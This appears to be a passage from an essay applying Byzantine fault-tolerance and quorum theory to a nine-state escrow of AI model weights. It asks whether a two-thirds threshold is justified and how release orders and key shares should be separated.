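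With signed messages, three generals can cope with one traitor. If a loyal commander signs an order to attack, a treacherous lieutenant who claims the order was to retreat has no signed retreat order to show. If the commander is the traitor and signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants show them to each other. Both then know the commander is a traitor and follow a rule they have agreed for this case, such as to retreat. Katz's ring argument also fails, because a dishonest Y would have to run a copy of the sender's program that signs "open" when the real sender has signed only "closed".

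In a larger group, traitors could try to hold back a second signed order until the last moment and then show it to only one loyal lieutenant, who would have no time to warn the others. To prevent this, loyal lieutenants ignore an order that arrives in round *k* unless it carries *k* signatures. A lieutenant who accepts a new order adds a signature and passes it on. The exchange lasts *f* + 1 rounds, so an order accepted in the last round carries *f* + 1 signatures. At least one signer must be loyal, and that general has already sent the order to everyone who had not signed it.

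With signatures, a group can therefore survive any number of traitors. Even if seven of nine members are dishonest, they cannot make the remaining two obey different orders. (With eight traitors, the one loyal member has nobody left to disagree with.)

Signatures also let two honest states with no direct link pass orders through other honest states. Lamport and colleagues proved that the signed procedure still works, with enough extra rounds, as long as a chain of honest states connects every honest pair. In a group of the minimum size, 3*f* + 1, their unsigned procedure needs a direct link between every two states.

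Katz stresses that using signatures requires all members to hold the same list of public keys, the numbers they use to check each other's signatures. States could exchange these when they set up the escrow. Lamport and colleagues add that every order needs a serial number, since otherwise a dishonest state could keep a signed order to open the weights and present it again a year later.

### Passing on an order and reaching a joint decision

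The result that a group of nine can tolerate seven dishonest members applies only to broadcast, in which the group passes on one member's order. In Byzantine agreement, every member starts with its own position. The honest members must all reach the same decision, and if they all started with the same position, they must decide on it.

Katz notes that agreement makes sense only if fewer than half of the members are dishonest, and leaves the reason as an exercise. Suppose that four of eight states are honest and want to keep the weights closed, while the other four are dishonest and behave exactly like honest states that want to open them. Everyone sees two groups of four, each following the rules. The decision must be "closed" if the first group is the honest one and "open" if the second is, but the messages are identical in both cases, so no procedure can decide correctly in both. Signatures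 don't help, because the dishonest states haven't forged anything.

If the honest members are in the majority, they can use broadcast to reach agreement. Each member broadcasts its position, so all the honest members hold the same list, and they adopt the majority position on it. When the honest members all start with the same position, they outvote the rest. With signatures in a synchronous network, agreement therefore takes 2*f* + 1 members, so nine members can tolerate four dishonest ones.

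This distinction also explains how Pease and colleagues could prove in 1980 that a group using signatures can survive any number of faulty members, while Lamport's note on that paper gives the requirement as 2*f* + 1. The theorem requires only that all the honest members get the same list of values, including the correct value for each honest member. To act on the majority of that list, they also need the honest entries to outnumber the others.

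### When messages may be late

The procedures so far require members to know when to stop waiting for a message. Lamport and colleagues point out that a member can detect a missing message only if message delays have a known limit and the members' clocks roughly agree. A network that meets these conditions is called synchronous. Suppose messages between states take at most 24 hours and their clocks differ by at most one hour. A member then allows 25 hours per round, and with up to two traitors it can safely act after three rounds, or 75 hours. Without a known limit, no waiting time is safe, because a member can't tell an honest state whose message is still on its way from a dishonest state that never sent one.

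Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if delays have no limit, no fixed set of rules can guarantee that the members reach agreement, even if the only possible fault is that one member stops responding. They concluded that solving the problem in practice called for more realistic assumptions about timing or for weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

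Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, supplied such a timing assumption. In a partially synchronous network, messages may suffer delays of any length for a while, but after some point they arrive promptly. The members do not know in advance when that point will come. The procedure must be safe throughout, so honest members may never reach different decisions however late the messages are. It has to be live only in the long run, so the members may have to wait until the delays end before they decide. (Dwork and colleagues also treat a version in which a limit on delays always exists but nobody knows what it is, and the bounds below are the same.)

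Even members that never lie can disagree when messages are late. Suppose that up to four of eight states may fall silent, and divide the eight into two groups of four. If the first group wants to open the weights and hears nothing from the second, it cannot wait forever, since the second may have gone for good. It eventually decides alone to open them. By the same reasoning, if the second group wants to keep the weights closed and hears nothing from the first, it eventually decides to keep them closed. If all eight states are working but messages between the groups are late enough, both groups decide alone and reach opposite decisions. A total of 2*f* members is therefore too few to tolerate *f* silent ones. Dwork and colleagues showed that 2*f* + 1 is enough.

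If members may also lie, the same reasoning works with three groups in place of two. Take nine states, up to three of which may be dishonest, and suppose that some procedure lets the honest ones always agree in the end. Dwork and colleagues' proof compares three situations:

| Situation | States 1–3 | States 4–6 | States 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honest, want to open | Honest, want to open | Dishonest, send nothing |
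| B | Dishonest, send nothing | Honest, want to keep closed | Honest, want to keep closed |
| C | Honest, want to open | Dishonest | Honest, want to keep closed |

In situation A, the six honest states all want to open the weights, so they must decide to open them. They cannot wait for states 7–9, which may never respond, so they decide after some finite time, say 30 days. In situation B, states 4–9 must decide to keep the weights closed, and they do so after, say, 40 days.

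In situation C, states 4–6 are dishonest, the other six are honest, and messages between states 1–3 and states 7–9 take 41 days to arrive. States 4–6 deal with states 1–3 exactly as they did in situation A, as if they wanted to open the weights and had heard nothing from states 7–9, and they deal with states 7–9 exactly as they did in situation B. For the first 30 days, states 1–3 therefore receive the same messages as in situation A, and they decide to open the weights. For the first 40 days, states 7–9 receive the same messages as in situation B, and they decide to keep the weights closed. The two groups of honest states have therefore made opposite decisions.

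A longer waiting period would not have helped, because the members do not know when the delay will end. If the procedure required every state to wait 60 days, the delay could last 61. The same proof works for any group of 3*f* members, divided into three parts of *f* members each.

Signatures do not help either. States 4–6 sign only their own statements, using their own keys, and never pass one side's messages to the other. In a synchronous network, the honest states would compare signed messages before acting and discover the contradiction. Here those messages arrive after both sides have decided, so the honest states may be able to prove that states 4–6 lied, but only after the contradictory orders have gone out.

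Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains*, explains the number with a simple count. An honest member cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* members, counting itself, because the other *f* may never respond. But those *f* may be honest members whose messages are late, in which case all *f* dishonest members are among the ones it has heard from. To outnumber them, the honest members it has heard from, at least *n* − 2*f*, must be more than *f*, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*. With nine states and *f* = 3, an honest state may have to decide after hearing from six, of which three are dishonest. With *f* = 2, it hears from seven, and at least five of those are honest. (Counting how many members two quorums must share also leads to 3*f* + 1.)

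The bound of 3*f* + 1 appears in two settings for unrelated reasons, which Roughgarden calls "completely different forces". In a synchronous network without signatures, it holds because faulty members can misrepresent what honest members said. Signatures prevent this and so remove the bound. In a partially synchronous network, the bound holds even with signatures, because members can't tell a late message from a missing one. Whether a group can rely on fewer members therefore depends on its communications as well as its cryptography. Whether diplomacy counts as synchronous is a separate question.

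Late messages matter more here than slow members. Dwork and colleagues also considered networks where messages arrive on time but members work at unpredictable speeds. There, signatures do reduce the requirement to 2*f* + 1, provided that a designated sender has signed the starting positions.

Systems that use secure chips still require 3*f* + 1 members in a partially synchronous network if the chips keep no lasting memory, according to a result listed in *start here*, the index of the blog Decentralized Thoughts. A sealed chip could be designed not to sign two contradictory statements, but without lasting memory, its owner can return it to a state before it signed the first statement and get it to sign the second.

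Dwork and colleagues also proved that 3*f* + 1 members are enough, by giving procedures with and without signatures. Honest members never reach different decisions, however long the delays last. With signatures, they all decide within 4(*n* + 1) rounds after messages begin to arrive promptly, which is 40 rounds for nine members.

### The bounds by assumption

In *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement*, Dufay, Paramonov and Wattenhofer (2026) reduced the amount of data that members have to exchange, but not the number of members needed. With signatures, their procedures reach agreement if fewer than half of the members are dishonest in a synchronous network, or fewer than a third in a partially synchronous one. These are the same bounds as in earlier work, and the paper describes both as optimal. The limit of a third also applies when delays have no bound, but members then have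 to make some choices at random to get round Fischer and colleagues' result.

In their summary, Dwork and colleagues set no limit on the number of dishonest members in a synchronous network with signatures. They allow a designated sender to sign the starting positions, which brings the task closer to broadcast. The table below lists the two tasks separately, and its last column applies each bound to nine members.

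| Faults | Network | Signatures | Task | Members needed to survive *f* faults | Largest *f* for nine members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence only | Partially synchronous | With or without | Agreement | 2*f* + 1 | 4 |
| Byzantine | Synchronous | Without | Broadcast or agreement | 3*f* + 1 | 2 |
| Byzantine | Synchronous | With | Broadcast | *f* + 2 (with fewer, no two honest members remain to disagree) | 7 |
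| Byzantine | Synchronous | With | Agreement | 2*f* + 1 | 4 |
| Byzantine | Partially synchronous | With or without | Agreement | 3*f* + 1 | 2 |

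## Why two quorums must overlap in an honest member

If all nine states had to approve every order, no group could act without the others' knowledge, but a single absent state could block every order. Most systems therefore let any large enough set of members, called a quorum, act for all of them. Two quorums that meet separately might issue contradictory orders unless some member belongs to both and refuses to approve the second order. Counting the members that two quorums must share is a shorter way to derive 3*f* + 1 than the impossibility proofs, and it helps show which of an escrow's decisions the bound applies to.

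### Members that only fall silent

Suppose an agreement among nine states allows the model to run at only one site at a time, and any five states can choose the site. The states never lie, but up to four may be out of contact. In March, states 1–5 choose a data centre in Canada. In April, states 5–9 meet to choose a site in Japan, and states 6–9 have heard nothing about the earlier decision. State 5 took part in that decision and can tell them. Any two groups of five share at least one state, because two separate groups would need ten states.

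*From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) explains why a group needs at least 2*f* + 1 members when up to *f* may stop responding. The group must be able to act without hearing from *f* members. But those *f* may only be slow, and up to *f* of the members that did take part may stop responding later. At least *f* + 1 must therefore take part in each decision, so that at least one member that knows of it still responds. Adding the *f* that may not have responded gives 2*f* + 1. For *f* = 4, the group needs nine members and quorums of five.

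### Members that lie

If state 5 is dishonest, it can sign both orders and tell neither group about the other. The two quorums still share a member, but that member does not prevent the contradiction.

Two quorums of *m* members have 2*m* places between them. There are only *n* members to fill those places, so at least 2*m* − *n* members must belong to both quorums. If up to *d* members are dishonest, the overlap is certain to include an honest one only if

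2m − n ≥ d + 1.

An honest member never signs two contradictory orders, so this condition prevents two quorums from approving them. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) notes that the smallest possible overlap can occur, so a weaker condition would not be enough. The smallest sufficient quorum is the first whole number above (*n* + *d*)/2.

Suppose there are seven states, and states 4 and 5 are dishonest. If an order needs only four signatures, two groups of signers can overlap in as few as 2 × 4 − 7 = 1 state. States 1–4 can sign an order to send the model to Canada while states 4–7 sign an order to send it to Japan. Only state 4 signs both orders, and each honest state signs only one, as the rules require.

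If an order needs signatures from five of the seven states, any two groups of signers share at least three states, one more than the number of dishonest states. Suppose states 4 and 5 are dishonest, and states 1–5 have signed the order for Canada. States 4, 5, 6 and 7 can sign the order for Japan, but it needs a fifth signature from state 1, 2 or 3. All three are honest and refuse because they have already signed for Canada.

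The quorum also has to be small enough for the honest members to form one without the others. If up to *f* members may be faulty, *m* can be at most *n* − *f*. With seven states, two of them dishonest, the five honest ones can form a quorum of five. A quorum of six would let the two dishonest states block every order by withholding their signatures.

Together the two requirements give the familiar bound *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, imagine that one quorum of *n* − *f* members stores a value and another quorum of the same size later reads it. The two quorums may have only *n* − 2*f* members in common, and *f* of those may be faulty, which could leave as few as *n* − 3*f* honest members in the overlap. At least one is needed, so *n* − 3*f* must be at least 1.

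For nine states, the possible quorums above one half compare as follows:

| Quorum | Smallest overlap | Dishonest states that cannot cause contradictory orders | Unco-operative states that still leave a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Each member added to the quorum adds two to the overlap, so raising the quorum from five to six lets the escrow withstand two dishonest states instead of none. A dishonest state can both sign contradictory orders and withhold its signature, so the limit for each quorum is the smaller number in the last two columns. No quorum in the table withstands more than two dishonest states, which agrees with *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

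These limits apply when a quorum may have to act before it hears from everyone else. In a synchronous network, where the honest states can compare signed orders before acting, an honest majority is enough.

### An honest member that forgets

The overlap protects the group only if its honest members remember what they signed. *When Can Stateless Recovery Defeat Byzantine Quorum Safety?* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) studies a member that follows the rules but loses its record of past votes in a crash while keeping its signing key. A government that restored its escrow computer from last month's backup would be in this position.

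Their example also has seven members, two dishonest ones and quorums of five. The forgetful member, the two dishonest ones and two others sign one order. After the crash, the forgetful member and the two dishonest ones sign a contradictory order with the remaining two. The two quorums share three members, as the formula requires, but none of the three refuses to sign the second order.

Mallick and Chebolu proved that contradictory orders are possible only if the dishonest members and the honest ones that have lost their records together number at least 2*m* − *n*. An honest state that loses its records therefore counts as one more dishonest state. With nine states, two of them dishonest, a quorum of six prevents contradictory orders only if no honest state has lost its records, while a quorum of seven prevents them even if two have.

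The attack requires more than a second signature from the forgetful state. In the seven-member example, both dishonest members must also sign both orders, and each of the other four must sign one of them. If any of those four refuses to sign either order, one order falls short of a quorum.

To avoid contradicting itself after a crash, a member should record each vote permanently before releasing its signature. If it crashes before the record is complete, nobody has received the signature. If it crashes afterwards, it can look up its vote and refuse to contradict it. The member must also prevent anyone from replacing the record with an older copy. Nine governments that vote a few times a year could keep their records on paper.

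### Signed and unsigned records

Quorums also protect a state that missed a decision and later asks the others what they decided. In that case, the required size of the overlap depends on whether the state can check their answers.

In *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, Malkhi and Reiter define both cases exactly for a set of servers that hold copies of the same data. A quorum system is a collection of sets of servers in which any two sets share a member. They describe possible failures by listing fail-prone sets, and assume that at least one of these contains all the faulty servers. In the simplest case, the list contains every set of *f* servers, but the definitions also cover failures that are likely to occur together, such as those of an alliance's members.

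For signed data, they define a **dissemination quorum system** by two conditions. For all quorums Q₁ and Q₂ and every fail-prone set B:

- Q₁ ∩ Q₂ ⊈ B, so the overlap always includes a server outside B.
- Some quorum Q has no member in B, so the faulty servers cannot block every quorum.

For unsigned data, a **masking quorum system** keeps the second condition but strengthens the first. For all quorums Q₁ and Q₂ and all fail-prone sets B₁ and B₂:

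- (Q₁ ∩ Q₂) \ B₁ ⊈ B₂, so even after one removes B₁ from the overlap, the rest does not fit inside any fail-prone set.

When the fail-prone sets are simply all the sets of *f* servers, the definitions reduce to counts:

| Quorum system | Data | Smallest overlap allowed | Servers needed | Smallest quorum | For nine servers, *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissemination | Signed | *f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | (*n* + *f* + 1)/2, rounded up | 6 |
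| Masking | Unsigned | 2*f* + 1 | 4*f* + 1 | (*n* + 2*f* + 1)/2, rounded up | 7 |

Malkhi and Reiter illustrate the signed case with a directory of public keys. An authority signs each entry, so a faulty server cannot alter one undetected. It can still ignore an update, such as one revoking a stolen key, and keep supplying the old entry. The reader needs a reply from only one honest server that has the update, because the update's signature shows that it is genuine and its timestamp shows that it is newer. The authority must sign the timestamp together with the entry, or a faulty server could put a later date on an old entry.

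Without signatures, one correct answer is not enough for a reader to identify the current entry. Suppose nine states, two of them dishonest, keep a register of which version of the model is in escrow, and each entry is just a version name and a serial number. Six states record a new version, and later a reader asks six states for the current one. Only three of those may have taken part in the update, and two of the three may be dishonest and withhold the new entry. The reader then receives the new entry from a single state, which could be lying as far as the reader can tell, and the old entry from the three honest states that missed the update.

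With quorums of seven, at least five of the states that answer took part in the update. Two of them may lie, but the other three report the new entry. The reader ignores any entry reported by fewer than three states, since two liars could have invented it. Among the rest, it takes the entry with the highest serial number, which rules out the old entry even if three or more states report it.

The reader cannot safely take the most common answer. In this example, the two liars can join the two honest states that missed the update in reporting the old entry, and outvote the states that report the new one by four to three. Malkhi and Reiter proved that a system whose readers choose this way needs at least 5*f* servers, so nine could tolerate only one faulty member.

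States that can exchange public keys when they set up the escrow have little reason to keep unsigned records. Signatures let them reduce the quorum from seven to six, so they can still act with one more state out of contact.

### How PBFT uses the overlap

A large enough quorum prevents contradictory orders but does not guarantee a decision. If three of the seven states sign for Canada, two sign for Japan and the two dishonest ones sign nothing, neither order gets the five signatures it needs. The states need a procedure for trying again without undoing anything a quorum has already approved.

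Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented such a procedure, PBFT, for computers that run copies of the same service. It uses 3*f* + 1 members and quorums of 2*f* + 1, or seven members and quorums of five when *f* = 2. In their tests, a file service they built with PBFT ran only 3 per cent slower than an ordinary one. Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026), in *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, say PBFT's quorum rule is still the most widely used in systems that tolerate Byzantine faults.

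All the copies must carry out the same requests in the same order. One member, the primary, numbers each request and sends it to the others. A faulty primary may give the same number to two different requests, so the members tell each other which request they have accepted under that number. A member waits until five members, including itself and the primary, support the same request.

Two requests cannot both reach this point under one number while the same primary is in charge. The five members that support one request and the five that support the other would have at least three members in common. At least one of those three is honest, and it would have had to accept both requests, which the rules forbid.

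The members then exchange another round of messages, in which each reports that it has seen a quorum support the request. A member carries out the request only after five members, including itself, have reported this. The extra round protects the decision if the primary fails. Without it, a member might carry out a request before any other member knew that a quorum supported it, and then drop out of contact.

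When the primary appears to have failed, another member takes over and collects reports from a quorum about what happened before, following the principle Liskov summarises as "we can trust the group but not the individuals". If any honest member has carried out a request, five members had each reported that a quorum supported it. At least one honest member among those five is also in the new primary's quorum and can produce evidence of that support, so the new primary must keep the request under its old number.

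PBFT keeps the copies consistent but does not keep their contents secret. Castro and Liskov warn that a faulty member may leak information to an attacker, and they suggest that secret sharing might protect some of the data. PBFT's quorum size of 2*f* + 1 therefore does not determine how many key shares should be required to open the weights.

### Which escrow decisions can conflict

Overlap matters only when two groups could approve conflicting requests. For example, a customer with $100 might try to spend all of it twice, so the groups that approve the two payments must have an honest member in common. *Secret Quorums*, by Perion, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Bazzi, discusses an arrangement that avoids this requirement. If the customer can make at most ten payments of no more than $10 each, the total can never exceed the balance, so smaller groups can approve the payments in parallel without overlapping.

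Rebuilding a key also creates no conflict. Suppose any three of nine states can rebuild it. States 1–3 and states 4–6 could each do so without knowing about the other group, and both would obtain the same key because all their shares lie on the same polynomial. This is true even if one group acted unwisely or against the agreement. The overlap condition therefore sets no lower limit on a threshold that serves only to recover the key, though secrecy still requires the threshold to exceed the number of dishonest states.

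Other decisions can conflict:

| Decision | A possible contradiction |
|---|---|
| Where to run the model | One order sends the only permitted copy to Canada, and the other sends it to Japan |
| How to end the escrow | One order tells the states to destroy their key shares, and the other tells them to release the weights |
| Which version to keep | Two orders replace the sealed model with different successors |
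| Whom to suspend | Each group suspends states whose votes the other group counts |

Whether two orders conflict can depend on the agreement's rules. If the rules allow the model to run in both Canada and Japan, the first pair of orders is harmless.

Contradictory suspensions are especially damaging because they affect every later vote. Suppose any five of nine states can suspend others, and state 5 is dishonest. States 1–5 suspend states 6–9, while states 5–9 suspend states 1–4. Each group now regards itself as the whole membership, and the two groups share no honest state that could stop further contradictions.

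Replacing the key shares can cause a conflict, even though rebuilding the key does not. Suppose the threshold is five and, after a communications failure, states 1–5 and states 5–9 each believe the other four states are gone for good. Each group rebuilds the key, deals new shares among its own five members, and destroys the old shares and the rebuilt key. If state 5 is dishonest and then withholds both of its new shares, four shares remain on one polynomial and four on another. Neither set is large enough to rebuild the key, and shares from different polynomials cannot be combined, so the honest states have lost the key. With a threshold of six, even two dishonest states could not have caused this, because at least one honest state would have been in both groups and refused to join the second replacement.

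A refusal to open the weights needs no order, since states can withhold their key shares. But a binding ban has to stop even states that have not heard about it. Naor and Wool (1998), in *Access Control and Signatures via Quorum Secret Sharing*, consider a company that sells access to satellite photographs and wants to cancel a customer's licence. Some of its servers may not have received the cancellation, and the customer may ask exactly those servers for access. The cancellation therefore has to reach enough servers that every group able to grant access includes at least one of them. Naor and Wool assume that the servers are honest but possibly out of date, and note that even then a threshold below half of the servers cannot guarantee consistent answers.

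If the two decisions need groups of different sizes, *q*₁ and *q*₂, the condition becomes *q*₁ + *q*₂ − *n* ≥ *d* + 1. With no dishonest members, this reduces to *q*₁ + *q*₂ > *n*. *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data* (Gifford) applies that simpler rule to reading and writing copies of a file, and *Flexible Paxos* (Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman, 2016) applies it to the two phases of an agreement procedure.

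With nine states, two of them dishonest, and a key threshold of four, a ban on opening the weights would be secure only if eight states had approved it. The two dishonest states could prevent that by refusing to sign. With a threshold of six, six approvals would be enough, and the seven honest states could provide them on their own.

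## Does a weight escrow need a two-thirds threshold?

In PBFT, a group of 3*f* + 1 members acts once 2*f* + 1 of them approve, which is always slightly more than two thirds. MacAskill's escrow opens once two thirds of its founding members agree. The resemblance suggests that fault-tolerance theory might justify his threshold, but the argument needs four premises:

1. The members must reach a single, consistent decision.
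2. Messages between their capitals may arrive late, with no known limit on the delay.
3. The escrow must survive the same number of faulty states for safety as for liveness.
4. Rebuilding the key must take as many key shares as a decision takes approvals.

The first three premises imply *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, so nine states can tolerate two faulty ones if a decision takes six or seven approvals. The fourth premise applies the same number to the key, so if all four hold, nine states need a key threshold of at least six. If any premise fails, six may still be a sensible threshold, but it needs a different justification.

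### Rebuilding the key and deciding to open the weights

The states need a way to agree on whether events have met the treaty's condition for opening the weights, because honest states can interpret the same events differently. They don't need one for rebuilding the key, since any six states that combine true key shares get the same key.

Suppose the treaty permits an opening if a government cuts off a member's access to the model. Access then stops. Four honest states think a government cut it off, three honest states think it is a technical fault, and the remaining two states are dishonest. If states vote by sending their key shares to a recipient, the two dishonest states can send theirs, bringing the total to six, and then tell the three doubters that they withheld them. Those three will believe that the weights are still sealed, and might not begin the inspections that the treaty requires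 after an opening.

A Byzantine agreement procedure would give all seven honest states the same answer, though not necessarily the right one. When honest members start out divided, the standard definition allows them to settle on either position. *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) adds a requirement called external validity, under which members accept only decisions that pass a test fixed in advance. For example, a release order might have to include a signed report from inspectors, and honest states would reject any order without one. This requirement prevents them from accepting an order with no report, but governments can still disagree about what a report means.

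A simpler treaty could avoid the need for agreement if states could only open the weights or leave them closed, and opening them meant handing over the key permanently. No order could then contradict another, and a state that missed the opening could learn of it later. Agreement becomes necessary once the treaty also allows orders that can conflict, such as where to run the model. The first premise is therefore true of most decisions under a realistic treaty, but not of rebuilding the key.

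### How late a message between governments can be

If messages always arrive within a known time, nine states that sign their messages can reach agreement despite four dishonest members instead of two. This assumption seems to suit diplomacy, because governments can allow days for a message rather than the fraction of a second that computer networks allow. If a cable fails, they can use a satellite link, an embassy or a courier.

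But allowing that much time makes decisions slow. Tolerating four dishonest states takes five rounds of signed messages. If each message may take a week, that is 35 days, which is longer than the suspension of Fable 5.

The time limit also has to hold during a war, when an enemy may cut cables, jam satellites and close borders. Designers of worldwide computer networks mostly refuse to rely on such limits. Groth and Shoup (2022), in *Design and analysis of a distributed ECDSA signing service*, call the synchronous model, which assumes such a limit, "highly unrealistic" for machines spread around the globe, because delaying an honest machine is generally easier than taking control of it. Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026), in *Chainlink DKG*, likewise rule out protocols that are secure only on a fully synchronous network. These objections apply less strongly to governments, because blocking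 every message to a capital for a week, including those that diplomats carry by hand, is much harder than delaying internet traffic for a few seconds.

The states would have to treat any member that misses the limit as faulty. *Granular Synchrony* (Giridharan, Abraham and colleagues, 2024) points out that under synchrony, a single late message means counting either its sender or its recipient as faulty. With nine states, each honest state that is cut off then counts as one of the four faults that the procedure can survive. The procedure also stops protecting that state, which may carry out an order that the others have rejected. This could be serious if the state hosts the only permitted copy of the model.

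The best reason to plan for late messages is that delays then hold up decisions instead of producing contradictory ones. Cachin and colleagues argue that time limits are hard to justify when safety depends on them and an adversary may control the network. The Internet Computer, as Groth and Shoup describe it, needs prompt messages only to make progress, so it stalls when messages are late but does not contradict itself. Late messages also can't cause contradictory orders among nine states that require six approvals, provided at most two of the states are dishonest. If the states require only five approvals and rely on a time limit, a long enough delay can let them issue two contradictory orders.

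### When only some links are prompt

Giridharan and colleagues studied networks between these extremes, in which some links always deliver messages within a known time and others may be slow for a while. Members sign their messages, and *n* is at least 2*f* + 1. Agreement is then possible if and only if the network meets the following condition, whichever *f* members are faulty:

- Every group of at least *n* − 2*f* honest members can get prompt messages to at least *f* + 1 honest members, counting those in the group itself.

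The messages may travel through other honest members. The two classical bounds are special cases of this condition, which holds for *n* = 2*f* + 1 if every link is prompt and requires *n* = 3*f* + 1 if no link is prompt.

With nine states, three of them dishonest, the condition means that no three honest states may be cut off from the other three. Suppose the founding members form two groups, one of the four on the western side of the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand) and one of the other five (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany). Messages are prompt within each group but may be slow between them. If Japan, Canada and Germany are dishonest, each group has three honest states, and the dishonest states can support a different order in each group. Each group then counts six participants, the most it can safely wait for, and acts.

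Four prompt links between the two groups would prevent this, provided that no two links share a state. Three dishonest states could then disable at most three links, leaving at least one to carry a warning. For example, the links could join Tokyo to Washington, Seoul to Berlin, Canberra to London, and Wellington to Ottawa.

To survive four dishonest states, all the honest ones must be able to reach each other promptly, whichever four are dishonest. Each state then needs prompt links to at least five others. The nine states can achieve this with 23 of their 36 possible links if they choose the right ones.

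Under this procedure, a state that receives a proposal forwards it to everyone and waits long enough for any contradictory proposal to arrive over the prompt links before it votes. The states need to know how long a prompt message can take, but not which links are prompt. If too many supposedly prompt links are slow, the states may again issue contradictory orders.

For an escrow, this means that whether the second premise holds depends partly on engineering. Governments cannot guarantee every connection in a war, but they may be able to protect a few well-chosen ones. They would have to maintain those links for as long as the escrow lasts, whereas a larger quorum needs no maintenance.

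### Hardware that refuses to sign twice

Special hardware can reduce the number of members needed to tolerate *f* dishonest ones from 3*f* + 1 to 2*f* + 1, even if messages may be late. Each state signs its statements with a sealed chip that numbers them in order and never uses a number twice. If a dishonest state tells one group to send the model to Canada and another to send it to Japan, the chip has to give the two statements different numbers, such as 17 and 18. The group that receives statement 18 sees that 17 is missing and refuses to go on without it.

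Nine states could then tolerate four dishonest ones and act on five approvals. Two groups of five may have only one state in common. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) notes that this state may be faulty, so the usual rule that any two quorums share an honest member no longer holds. The chip compensates by making it impossible for a state to support two conflicting orders unnoticed.

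*Recipe* (2025) cites a 2012 proof by Clement and colleagues that the chips are not enough without signatures that members can pass on to others as evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the Tendermint consensus protocol, describes a design that combines the chips with such signatures and reaches decisions with *f* + 1 votes out of 2*f* + 1.

An order with five approvals may be weak evidence of what the honest states want, because if four of the nine states are dishonest, only one honest state may have signed it. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) shows that, with signatures and hardware of this kind, members can reach the same decision despite any dishonest minority, but they can tolerate fewer dishonest members if the decision must also come from an honest member's starting position. The chips would stop the dishonest states from sending the model to two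 places, but not from sending it to the wrong place if they persuaded one honest state to help.

The hardware helps only if most members have it. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (Gunn, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a group in a partially synchronous network can exceed the usual limit on faults only if at least 2*f* + 1 members have such chips, where *f* is the number of faulty members the group must survive. In a group of nine states, seven need chips to survive three dishonest members, and all nine need them to survive four. Gunn and colleagues also warn that chips become obsolete, and that members may stop trusting a model of chip after someone finds a flaw in it. If one of the nine states has to retire its chip, the group can no longer count on surviving four dishonest members.

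The main difficulty is that a government would physically hold the chip meant to restrain it. The lower bound assumes, as *uBFT* (2022) states, that the trusted part may stop working but never misbehaves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the right standard against states is hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of their study of hardware-enabled guarantees for AI chips, consider evidence of tampering sufficient for checking past behaviour. For promises about future behaviour, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the device before an attacker can extract its keys.

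A member that promises never to sign two contradictory orders could still do so later. If inspectors find a broken seal a month afterwards, the model may already be running in two countries. But an escrow would need only nine signing devices, so other members' inspectors could guard each one continuously, which would be impractical for the many thousands of chips in a data centre. Until the states trust this arrangement, they have good reason to keep the larger quorum.

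### A signed order first, key shares second

The third premise uses one number, *f*, for both safety and liveness. Safety and liveness can have different numbers, because a state that might lose contact is not necessarily one that might lie.

The fourth premise fails because the states can separate the decision to open the weights from the rebuilding of the key. They could do this in three steps:

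1. States that want to open the weights sign a release order, which names the model, the recipient and the permitted use. The order becomes valid when a quorum, here six of the nine, has signed it.
2. Someone shows the order to the states that hold key shares. Each honest state checks the signatures and, if the order is valid, sends its key share to the named recipient in encrypted form.
3. The recipient rebuilds the key once enough shares arrive.

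Honest states never release a key share without a valid order. The dishonest states therefore cannot open the weights by themselves if they hold fewer key shares than the key threshold and cannot assemble a quorum. The key threshold only has to exceed the number of dishonest states, so it can be as low as three when two states are dishonest.

Cachin and colleagues used this design in 2001 for servers that handle confidential requests. A client encrypts a request, and the servers agree on its place in the queue before they contribute their shares of the decryption. A dishonest server therefore cannot read the request early and get its own request processed first. If up to *t* servers are dishonest, the group must have more than 3*t* servers to agree on the order, but it needs only *t* + 1 shares to decrypt. A group of nine servers with *t* = 2 therefore needs three shares to decrypt a request.

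*CALYPSO* (Kokoris-Kogias, Alp and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system for sharing confidential documents. One group of machines keeps a public log of who may read what, and another, the trustees, holds shares of the decryption key. A reader first records a request in the log and then shows the trustees proof that the log accepted it. A log that uses Byzantine agreement needs the usual 3*f* + 1 members, but only 2*f* + 1 trustees are needed, and *f* + 1 of their shares are enough to decrypt. The two groups may be the same machines or entirely different ones.

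The log also helps enforce bans. Without a log, a ban on opening the weights has to reach enough key holders that the rest cannot rebuild the key. In CALYPSO, the log records permissions and withdrawals in a single sequence, so a reader who lost permission before making a request cannot produce a valid proof, even if the trustees have not heard about the withdrawal.

Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues also describe an attack that an escrow would have to prevent. In a simpler version of their system, an outsider could copy someone else's encrypted key shares into a new request, name herself as the permitted reader and trick the trustees into decrypting them. Their full system prevents this by cryptographically tying each secret to the rules about who may read it. A release order should similarly identify the exact model and recipient, or a dishonest state might use an order for an old model to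 obtain the key to a new one.

### Choosing the key threshold separately

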